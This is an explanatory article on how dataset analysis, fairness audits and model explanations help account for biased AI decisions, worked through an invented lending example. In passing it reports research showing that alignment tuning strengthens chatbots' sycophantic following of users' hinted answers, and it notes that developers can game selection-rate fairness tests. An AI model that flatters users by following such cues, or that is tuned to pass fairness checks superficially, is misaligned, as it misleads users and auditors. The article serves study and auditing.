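# Dataset analysis, fairness audits and model explanations: how they work together to explain AI behaviour

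## What do dataset analysis, fairness audits and model explanations each look at?

Dataset analysis, fairness audits and model explanations are three ways to find out why an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats people as it does. Dataset analysis measures and documents the data developers used to train or test a system. It covers who is in the data, how each record got its label, and which recorded facts stand in for others. A fairness audit, or bias audit, compares a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. A model explanation describes how a system turned its inputs into an output.

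Most of these systems are built with machine learning. Developers supply a large set of past cases, and a program searches them for correlations that help predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. These correlations make up the model. Banks can use such models to grant consumer credit and set interest rates, employers to choose among job applicants, and public bodies to decide who gets housing assistance or unemployment benefits, as Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe. The people affected often cannot tell why a system decided as it did, so they have difficulty judging whether it discriminated.

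Researchers disagree about whether dataset analysis and fairness audits are forms of explanation or separate checks needed alongside one.

### A lending example

In an invented example for comparing the tools, a lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. Its model uses only the applicant's type of postcode, approving everyone from a "prime" postcode and refusing everyone else. Prime postcodes account for 600 of the applicants in group A and 300 in group B. In both groups, 80% of the applicants from prime postcodes would repay a loan, as would 50% of the others.

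| Group | Postcode | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prime | 600 | 480 | 120 | Approve |
| A | Other | 400 | 200 | 200 | Refuse |
| A | All | 1,000 | 680 | 320 | 600 approvals |
| B | Prime | 300 | 240 | 60 | Approve |
| B | Other | 700 | 350 | 350 | Refuse |
| B | All | 1,000 | 590 | 410 | 300 approvals |

The model approves applicants from group A twice as often as applicants from group B, even though it doesn't use group membership as an input and applies the same rule to everyone. Of the 680 people in A who would repay, 480 get a loan, compared with 240 of the 590 in B who would repay. The question is where this difference comes from, and whether any fault lies in the model, the data, or where people in each group live.

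No real lender has all of this table, because a lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to them. Its records cannot show that 550 of the refused applicants would have repaid.

### Protected attributes and proxies

Group membership here serves as a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law or the auditor forbids as a basis for discrimination. Postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. In *On Explaining Unfairness*, Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) say that zip codes may be a proxy for race, personality tests for disability and résumé keywords for gender.

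Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not work because other inputs act as proxies for it. A single input, such as a first name, can carry the same information, and so can a combination of inputs, such as a browsing history. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs, with more accurate predictions indicating stronger proxies.

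An average of that sort can miss a local problem. Suppose an input is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for a handful of people inside it. It reveals little about the group as a whole, but it identifies that handful as members with certainty, and a complex model can use it to treat them differently. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) therefore scores an input by the value or range of values with the highest share of group members. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, also adjusts the threshold to the size of the group. Suppose the rule were instead to flag any input with a range in which 95% of people belong to the group. For a group that makes up half the population, members would have to be 19 times as likely as non-members to fall in that range. For a group that makes up 3%, they would have to be 614 times as likely, so the rule would almost never flag a proxy for a small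 minority.

Under a narrower definition, which Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely through its association with the group. The lender's postcode is not a proxy in this sense, because prime-postcode applicants repay more often even among members of A, but it is one in the broad sense, because a prime-postcode applicant is twice as likely to come from A as from B. So the lender can truthfully call postcode a real predictor of repayment, while a critic can truthfully say that it carries information about group membership. The broad sense seems better for tracing causes, because it lets an investigator record the link first and argue about its justification afterwards.

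### What goes in and what comes out

| | Dataset analysis | Fairness audit | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the system learn from? | How do its results differ between groups? | How did it reach this output? |
| Takes in | Training or test records, labels, documentation | Decisions, group labels and, for some measures, true outcomes | The model and usually one person's inputs |
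| Returns | Counts, label rates, links between inputs and groups | Rates for each group and the gaps between them | Scores for inputs, a changed input, a readable rule, or a set of internal parts |
| One decision or many | Many records, no decisions | Many decisions | Usually one; some methods describe the whole model |
| Access | The data | Past decisions with group labels, or queries | Queries, or the model's internals |

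An analyst can examine data before any model exists. Ceccon and colleagues look for groups with too few records, proxies, and label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and what the model is meant to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, lists five routes to unintended discrimination: the choice of what to predict, the labelling of examples, the collection of data, the selection of inputs, and proxies. All five lie in the data or in decisions about it, which is a good reason to examine the data first.

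However, the data alone do not determine what the system does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that developers can get many different models from the same training data, and that these may vary widely in accuracy and fairness. In the lending case, for example, a lender willing to accept a 50% chance of repayment would approve all 2,000 applicants on the same data, which would eliminate the gap in approvals.

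A fairness audit starts with a system's results. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. The auditor may be an employee, but not one who built the system. Usage of the term varies, and the paper also counts studies of training datasets as audits ("data audits"), but separates them from audits of models and products because the methods differ. A fairness audit reports results for groups, such as the share of each that gets a loan, but doesn't explain why any one applicant was refused.

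Model explanations give reasons for a model's outputs, and they come in several forms. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP, the best-known family of these methods, averages what an input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For a model *f* and a person with inputs *x*, Fragkathoulas and colleagues write this as the *x′* that minimises distance(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation method because a person can read its rule directly, though simple models may lose accuracy on complicated data. Analysis of internal components traces an output to parts of the model, such as groups of units in a neural network.

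The lender's model is about as interpretable as a model can be, because it has only one input, postcode. A feature attribution would attribute the whole decision to postcode, and the counterfactual for a refused applicant would be the same application from a prime address. All the methods would give consistent explanations, and none of their outputs would include group A or group B.

### Access

Cen and Alur compare four things that a company might open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the numbers it acquired in training), and the trained model. Only the trained model is enough to determine how the deployed system behaves. They conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*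 (2024) argues for white-box and "outside-the-box" access as well. White-box access covers the model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Outside-the-box access covers data, code and documentation. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

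The access needed to explain a model depends on the method. Many feature attribution and counterfactual methods only need to query the model, while analysis of its internal components needs white-box access. A refused loan applicant normally has neither kind of access and must rely on whatever explanation the lender chooses to give.

Some fairness audits have used less than black-box access. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the algorithm that the Dutch Tax Administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), the institute had only a confusion matrix for each group, a table that counts a system's correct and mistaken decisions of each type. It could not query the model and had no data on the model's inputs. The comparison between groups still served as evidence of indirect discrimination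 in legal proceedings against the government. Records like these can answer questions about past decisions, but an auditor needs to query a system to find out how it would treat cases that have not yet come up.

A fairness audit can mislead if it has too few records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, built on data about some 25,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. The rates at which the model flagged Black and White people differed by 7 percentage points. When the auditor received only 1,000 records, more than 10% of the simulated audits found a gap in the opposite direction, and with 500 records, a quarter did. Such errors were very unlikely when the true disparity was large, as it is in the lending example.

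Group labels are often harder to get than decisions. Sharma writes that lenders seldom observe race directly and usually estimate it, commonly from surname and address. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the same workaround where law or privacy rules make the real labels unavailable. By contrast, Cen and Alur report that New York City's law on automated hiring tools prohibits the use of inferred race or sex in the bias audits it requires. Inferred labels can distort an audit. Suppose an auditor of the invented lender had no group labels and assigned each applicant to the likelier group based on postcode. Every prime-postcode applicant would count as A and everyone else as B, and the audit would find that the lender approved all of A and none of B.

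### Explanations, or checks beside them?

One lending case involved all three kinds of evidence. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts, though it denied them. In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary, discretionary human choices and had never tested its models for unequal effects. Until 2017, one input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college or university, which the office alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The office also alleged that Earnest gave refused applicants inaccurate reasons, partly because the menu staff chose from left out some of the educational inputs the models used. It listed the missing tests and the inaccurate reasons as separate violations.

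People who want an AI system explained also ask about its data and fairness. *Questioning the AI* (2020) reports interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users wanted to know. Besides "why" and "what if", users asked about the size of the training data, its possible biases and its coverage of critical sub-groups. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), a later study by some of the same researchers, five of nine participants asked about the training data of a system for predicting adverse medical events. One question was "on what patient population might it work worse", which is what a fairness audit examines. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) defines explanations as answers to users' questions. By that definition, all three tools produce explanations, and some official standards take a similarly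 broad view. Demand for these answers is uneven, though, and the IBM designers often ranked "why this decision" near the top and performance at the bottom.

The argument for keeping the tools separate is that each can establish some things alone. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles that connect explanation methods with fairness. They note that comparing rates across groups can show whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion without any explanation method, and they recommend treating explanation as one tool among many. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, likewise hold that outsiders can assess a system against a standard whether or not anyone can explain it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) claims there is a consensus that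 fairness auditing requires explanatory insight as well as statistics. "Consensus" is too strong, since Deck and colleagues cite published work to the contrary.

This dispute is partly about terminology and partly about whether one tool's result can substitute for another's. A refused applicant from group B who is told "your postcode is not prime" has a true and complete account of the lender's rule, but cannot learn from it that the lender approves group A twice as often. An auditor who has only the approval counts, 600 for group A and 300 for group B, knows about the gap but cannot tell that postcodes are involved.

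## What can the training data explain about a system's behaviour?

The invented lender's application records show a link between postcode and group that is missing from its approval counts. It is harder to establish how much of a finished system's behaviour comes from such links, or from gaps and errors in the records, and experiments on this have given mixed results.

### Where the data came from

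An analysis usually starts with the data's provenance, meaning who collected it, when and why, and what they changed or left out. Datasheets and data cards are standard forms on which a dataset's creators can record this. The *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, draws on several such forms. It recommends recording a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance, as well as the judgement calls its creators made. Its sample questions include who funded the dataset, and what its creators included and why.

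The reason for collecting a dataset matters because data gathered for one purpose can mislead when reused for another. Partnership on AI therefore recommends a new review whenever a team changes or expands a dataset's purpose.

Micheli, Hupont and colleagues (2023), in *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches*, went through more than 2,200 papers for the European Commission's research centre and found 36 original approaches to documenting data or AI systems. Documentation was still uncommon in practice at the time, but they expected new European laws to make some of it compulsory.

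For the lender, the most useful line in a datasheet would be a statement that its repayment records cover only people it approved.

### Who is in the data, and with what labels

Next, for each group, the analyst counts the records and how many have missing values, and calculates the share with the favourable label (here, "repaid").

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
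| Loans with a known outcome | 600 | 300 |
| Applications with no known outcome | 40% | 70% |
| Repaid, among known outcomes | 80% | 80% |
| Would repay, among all applicants | 68% | 59% |

The lender cannot see the last row. The label rates are equal in the records it does have, but the missing outcomes are a warning sign, since B makes up half of the applicants but only a third of the people whose outcome is known.

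Real datasets have similar gaps. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) used several collections of skin images for experiments on cancer detection. In a Brazilian collection, 804 of 2,298 records did not give the patient's sex. After the researchers removed those records and every case without a biopsy, 67% of the women's lesions and 74% of the men's were malignant. In a larger international archive, the figures after cleaning were 19% for women and 21% for men. The Brazilian rates are probably so high because doctors biopsy lesions that look suspicious, much as the lender learns outcomes only for applicants who looked safe.

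Cleaning can also change the label rates. The international archive had 71,035 images, 12% of them malignant. Removing incomplete records, duplicates and multiple images of the same patient left 35,884, of which 20% were malignant. An analyst should therefore calculate the label rates before and after cleaning.

Label errors are harder to find because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one. Suppose the lender's staff wrongly recorded 30 of the 240 repaid loans in group B as defaults. The label rate for B would fall from 80% to 70%, and nothing in the table would distinguish this from a real difference in repayment. Someone would have to check a sample of the labels against the original payment records. That check would not help where the label is accurate but measures the wrong thing, as when a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs.

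Sometimes the group labels are uncertain. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web, with no record of who was in the pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find nearly 200 million people in the images and label their apparent gender and race. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people were the largest racial group, at about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, but the software could not assign a race to more than half of the people.

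The researchers then had two people label 648 of the images by hand. On race, the two people's agreement with each other (0.654) was only slightly higher than their agreement with the software (0.638), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A count of racial groups in such data therefore depends partly on the labeller's judgement. The people and the software never disagreed about whether someone was a man or a woman, although they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was clear enough to label.

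Such counts also show what the captions link to each group. Among images whose captions contained a crime-related word, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high.

### Testing for proxies

A proxy test predicts the protected attribute from the other inputs. The usual measure of its performance is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of A gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of B, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

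The lender has only one input, so its model scores prime postcodes 1 and the others 0. The chance that the person from A has a prime postcode and the person from B does not is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The chance that they tie, because both have prime postcodes or neither does, is (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.46. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65.

The AUC measures how much information about the group is available to a model, not how much of it the model uses. Postcode is only a moderate proxy for group, but it leads to twice as many approvals in one group as in the other because it is the only input the lender's model uses.

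A model can also perform about equally well across groups when its inputs carry information about group membership. Raumanns and colleagues trained one model to detect cancer and predict the patient's sex from the same image. When trained on equal numbers of men and women, it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.732, so a close-up of a mole carries more information about sex than the lender's postcodes do about group. Yet this model detected cancer about equally well in both sexes.

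The result also depends on which records the analyst uses. The proxy shows up only in the applications, because everyone in the lender's loan book has a prime postcode. Every comparison within the loan book is therefore a tie, and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

### When the data predict the outputs

The cleanest way to test whether the make-up of a dataset matters is to change it and hold everything else fixed. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) does this for deepfake detectors, programs that try to tell real videos of people talking from fake ones. It compares two training sets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, matched on the number of different people and the software used to make the fakes. One set was demographically balanced. In the other, 65.3% of the people were male, 39.7% were White and 11.4% were Black. The detectors performed better overall when trained on the balanced set, and their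 results differed less between groups.

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) also reports that training on a balanced collection of faces gave more even accuracy than training on two older collections. This is weaker evidence about the effect of balance itself, because the new collection also included small children and people over seventy, whom the older ones mostly left out.

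Nobody can retrain the largest models hundreds of times, so researchers look for correlations instead. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women among the LAION-400M images whose captions included each word. They then measured how strongly the same words were associated with women in CLIP, which matches images with text, and in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a written prompt. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures for each word. A straight line fitted to the dataset figures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images, and for about 64% in Stable Diffusion's. Their results for race were inconclusive because the data contained too few relevant images of people who were not White.

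The paper summarises this as predicting "60–70% of gender bias". The percentage describes how consistently words with more male images in the data also have more male outputs, not how much of the size of the bias the data account for. For example, if a model doubled every imbalance in its data, a straight line would still fit perfectly.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models, which covered 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. They tested for bias by checking, for example, whether each model placed European American names or faces closer to pleasant words and images than African American ones. The choice of dataset predicted bias better than any other factor they considered, and architecture made little difference. Models trained on datasets that developers had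 filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to show stronger bias. This is a warning for readers of datasheets, because a developer might well describe such filtering as quality control.

### Amplification

A model's predictions can show a larger gap between groups than its training data do, which researchers call bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated marking of English learners' answers, measures it as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the labels.

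In the lending example, 68% of group A and 59% of group B would repay, a gap of 9 percentage points. The model approves 60% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 30 points, so it amplifies the difference by 21 points. This happens because the model approves every applicant with an 80% chance of repaying and rejects every applicant with a 50% chance. The same calculation on the loan book alone gives an amplification of zero, because everyone in it was approved and 80% of each group repaid.

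The baseline has caused just as much trouble in research on image generators. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why a model that learns to imitate its data should exaggerate them. They chose 62 occupations and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they took 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned it. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, they defined amplification as

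*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

If 25% of the training images of engineers show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, the training share is 25 points from an even split and the generated share is 40 points from it, so the amplification is *A* = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The measured amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts.

Much of this came from the comparison itself, because more than half of the captions stated the person's gender and the test prompts never did. Caption writers mentioned gender more often when the person was unusual for the job. They did so in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that leave gender out, and these mostly accompany pictures of men. The researchers repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts.

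| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions that do not state gender | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions specified a gender. The 2.05 in the last row is a fairer estimate of what remains when the wording matches. The data therefore explain most of the outputs in this case, provided that the analyst looks at the right part of the data. Even so, someone who types "an engineer" still gets nine men out of ten.

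Other studies use the workforce as the baseline. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that four generations of Stable Diffusion showed women less often than US employment statistics do, by 20 to 46 points on average. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images with global labour data for 75 professions and found that the share of men was 8.48 points higher in the images. These comparisons measure how far the images differ from the actual workforce, but they cannot show whether a model exaggerated its data or copied data that were already skewed.

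Settings unrelated to the data also affect a system's behaviour. Image generators like Stable Diffusion begin with random noise and remove it over a number of steps, which the user can choose. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pictures of digits, 90% of which had a background colour that matched the digit. The same trained model produced the matching colour less often than in the data when it used few steps, and more often when it used many. When they asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps moved the share of men between 94.9% and 98.7%.

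### Where the inference from data to behaviour fails

Counting the training records would be enough to predict whether a model is fair only if skewed data always produced skewed models and balanced data always produced fair ones. The skin cancer experiments of Raumanns and colleagues test this well because they deliberately varied the mix of patients in the training data, then tested every model on a balanced set of images.

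Changing the proportion of men and women in the training data had uneven effects. A standard model trained on men alone, or on 95% men, detected cancer clearly better in men than in women, but one trained on 95% women did about equally well for both sexes. Balancing the data by age did not remove the gap between age groups. The models did best on patients aged 50 or under even when that group made up 5% of the training images and people over 70 made up 65%. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and uneven pigment make lesions on older skin harder to read. They ran no significance tests and call the work exploratory, so small differences deserve little weight.

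Two earlier studies that they describe also suggest that a group's share of the training data does not by itself determine how well a system works for that group. In 2022, Sies and colleagues tested a commercial skin cancer classifier whose training data were mostly from men, and found no significant difference in performance between the sexes. The training set had over 150,000 images, which may have included enough from women for the classifier to learn from. In 2023, Klingenberg and colleagues trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans of equal numbers of men and women, and it worked markedly better for women, which suggests that a task can be harder for one group even when both are equally represented.

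Chance also affects a system's behaviour. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point and the order of the data. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. The overall scores on one test were within 3.94 percentage points of each other, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. An analyst with only one of these models might have searched the training data for the cause of a result that came from the random seed.

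In a comparison of 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the overall score by 3.70 points for one body of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. These results don't fit well with a simple rule that filtering makes models more biased or less biased.

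*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they hold the job in reality. Nobody can yet calculate what share of women the training data should contain, and simply setting it to the target share does not work. The paper also cites experiments from 2022 in which classifiers amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing they were learning to predict. These findings are a start on a theory, but they come from small, controlled settings.

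### What later training changes

Developers now usually train a large model in stages, first pretraining it on a huge general dataset and then fine-tuning it on smaller, more specialised data. An analyst who examines only one of these datasets may miss the one that explains the behaviour in question.

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining data or fine-tuning data explains more of a system's behaviour. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) looked at tasks such as guessing people's occupations from their biographies. Altering the pretrained model made little difference to the bias in the fine-tuned model. The proportion of women among each occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data predicted that bias better.

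Yahia and colleagues studied more than 780 saved copies of language models from different points in training and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In one model, stereotyped preferences appeared within about the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned which words tend to occur together. Later stages changed these preferences only slightly.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined reasoning errors that people also make, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. They swapped the fine-tuning data of two language models and found that the pattern across 32 biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning still changed individual scores substantially. On one test of believability, scored from −1 to 1, the original fine-tuning had moved one model's score from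 0.04 to −0.32 and the other's from −0.03 to 0.50.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies how chatbots tend to follow hints in a question, such as an answer the user suggests. Pretrained models almost never did this. The later training that turns them into assistants made the internal signal for following hints three to five times as strong.

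These results are compatible if different training data explain different behaviours. Pretraining data seem to explain a model's general associations fairly well, at least in the small and medium-sized models that researchers can study this closely. For a task or habit that the model learned later, the data from that later training are more informative.

### When the data are secret

Analysts often have no access to a system's training data. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women, whereas Stable Diffusion favoured men. OpenAI had not published DALL-E's training images or the details of its architecture, so the researchers could not tell whether the images or the architecture caused the difference.

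There are partial substitutes for the training data. One is to examine similar public data, as Girrbach and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion. Its makers trained it on parts of a larger collection from the same source as LAION-400M, and the fit was about as good as for CLIP. Another is to test the model's associations directly, as Ghate and colleagues did, and compare them with those of models whose data are known. A proxy test does not need the training data, so anyone with the lender's 2,000 applications and the applicants' groups could calculate the 0.65.

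Inferring what is in the training data from a system's outputs is riskier. Biderman and colleagues recount that when DALL-E 2 produced mostly White men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model or its training data, so an outsider who judged the data by the pictures would have reached the wrong conclusion.

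Documentation from the developer would help, but it has limits. A company may keep it vague because, as Partnership on AI points out, a frank account of why it built a dataset can reveal its strategy. The dataset's creators may also not know the answers. Nobody could have reported the number of women in LAION-400M until someone had labelled the people in it. Even complete and honest documentation describes the data, not what a model does with them. The lender's would correctly list 900 loans, one input and a repayment rate of 80% in both groups, but it would not show that some refused applicants would have repaid.

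## What does a fairness audit establish, and what does it leave unexplained?

A fairness audit uses simple arithmetic to compare rates across groups, but it can compare several different rates, and the same decisions can look fair by one and unfair by another.

### The measures

The table shows five common measures for the invented lender. "Repayers" are applicants who would repay a loan, including those who didn't get one.

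| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ applicants | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60 | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.30 |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 0.60 ÷ 0.60 = 1 | 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 480 ÷ 680 = 0.71 | 240 ÷ 590 = 0.41 |
| False positive rate | approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers | 120 ÷ 320 = 0.375 | 60 ÷ 410 = 0.146 |
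| Positive predictive value | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 480 ÷ 600 = 0.80 | 240 ÷ 300 = 0.80 |

A model has demographic parity when selection rates are equal across groups. It has equal opportunity when true positive rates are equal, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. It has predictive parity when positive predictive values are equal, so that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. The lender's model has predictive parity but fails every other test.

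The word "positive" means different things in different fields. Here a positive decision grants a loan, so a false positive is a loan to someone who won't repay it, and the lender bears much of the cost. In criminal justice, "positive" usually means "high risk", and a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail.

The lender's records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can calculate selection rates and positive predictive values but not true and false positive rates. It can therefore report one kind of fairness measure that its model fails and one that it passes, but not the share of good borrowers it turned away in each group.

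The last three measures in the table also depend on accurate records of who repaid. If staff recorded some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, as in the earlier example, the model would appear to fail the one test it passes. Bad labels can also hide a disparity. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from a study of age discrimination in hiring. After they equalised the groups' base rates, their classifiers looked unbiased by the usual measures, but a 10% disparity remained once they corrected label bias in the test data. In some conditions, the direction of the measured discrimination reversed.

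### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule applies to employment, not lending, but the lender's ratio of 0.50 is far below the 0.80 threshold.

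A ratio can be low by chance when there are few applicants, so auditors often add a significance test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of one company's hiring software, count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the following statistic is at least 1.96 in size:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *r* is the selection rate of both groups combined. For the lender, *r* is 900 ÷ 2,000 = 0.45, the denominator is 0.0222, and *z* is 0.30 ÷ 0.0222 = 13.5. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance.

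If each group had only 20 applicants, with 12 approvals in A and 6 in B, the impact ratio would still be 0.50, but *z* would be 1.91, too low to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60% and 58%, *z* would be 2.9 and the ratio 0.97. The gap would probably be real, but the ratio would be well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

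Ferrara (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing a single number with a fixed threshold produces false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to group size and calculate the smallest disparity the data could reveal. This seems a clear improvement for audits of small groups, where "no violation found" often means only that there were too few people to find one.

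Passing or failing the four-fifths rule does not settle whether an employer discriminated. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for treating the rule as the whole of disparate impact law, which covers neutral-looking practices with unequal effects, when it is only one part. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, add that developers can game tests of selection rates when they use them as a target while building a model, and recommend combining several measures.

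The rule may also lose its official standing in US employment law, though auditors could still calculate the ratio. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

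### Why the lender's model cannot pass every test

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used one equation to show why a model can satisfy predictive parity and still have unequal error rates. In the equation, *p* is a group's base rate (here, the share who would repay), PPV is the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Among approved applicants, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV non-repayers for each repayer. At a PPV of 0.80 that is 0.20/0.80, or one non-repayer for every four repayers. In a group of *n* people, the approved repayers number *n* × *p* × TPR, and the approved non-repayers number *n* × (1 − *p*) × FPR. Putting these together gives

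FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova writes the last term as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the lender refuses. The equation holds for both groups in the lending example:

- **Group A:** 0.68/0.32 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.706 = 0.375
- **Group B:** 0.59/0.41 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.407 = 0.146

Predictive parity makes the middle term equal in the two groups. The first term is larger in A because more people in A would repay, so the false positive rate is 0.53 times the true positive rate in A but 0.36 times in B. The two groups therefore cannot have both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes two exceptions, which are equal base rates and a model that makes no false positives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar result for risk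 scores.

The equation still allows the groups to match on one of the two rates. A model could in principle satisfy both predictive parity and equal opportunity, with a PPV of 0.80 and a true positive rate of 0.71 in both groups, and false positive rates of 0.375 in A and 0.254 in B. The lender cannot build such a model from postcodes, because it would have to approve about 416 repayers from B, and only 240 of B's repayers live in prime postcodes. The gap in equal opportunity therefore comes partly from the lender's crude input, and better information about applicants could narrow it.

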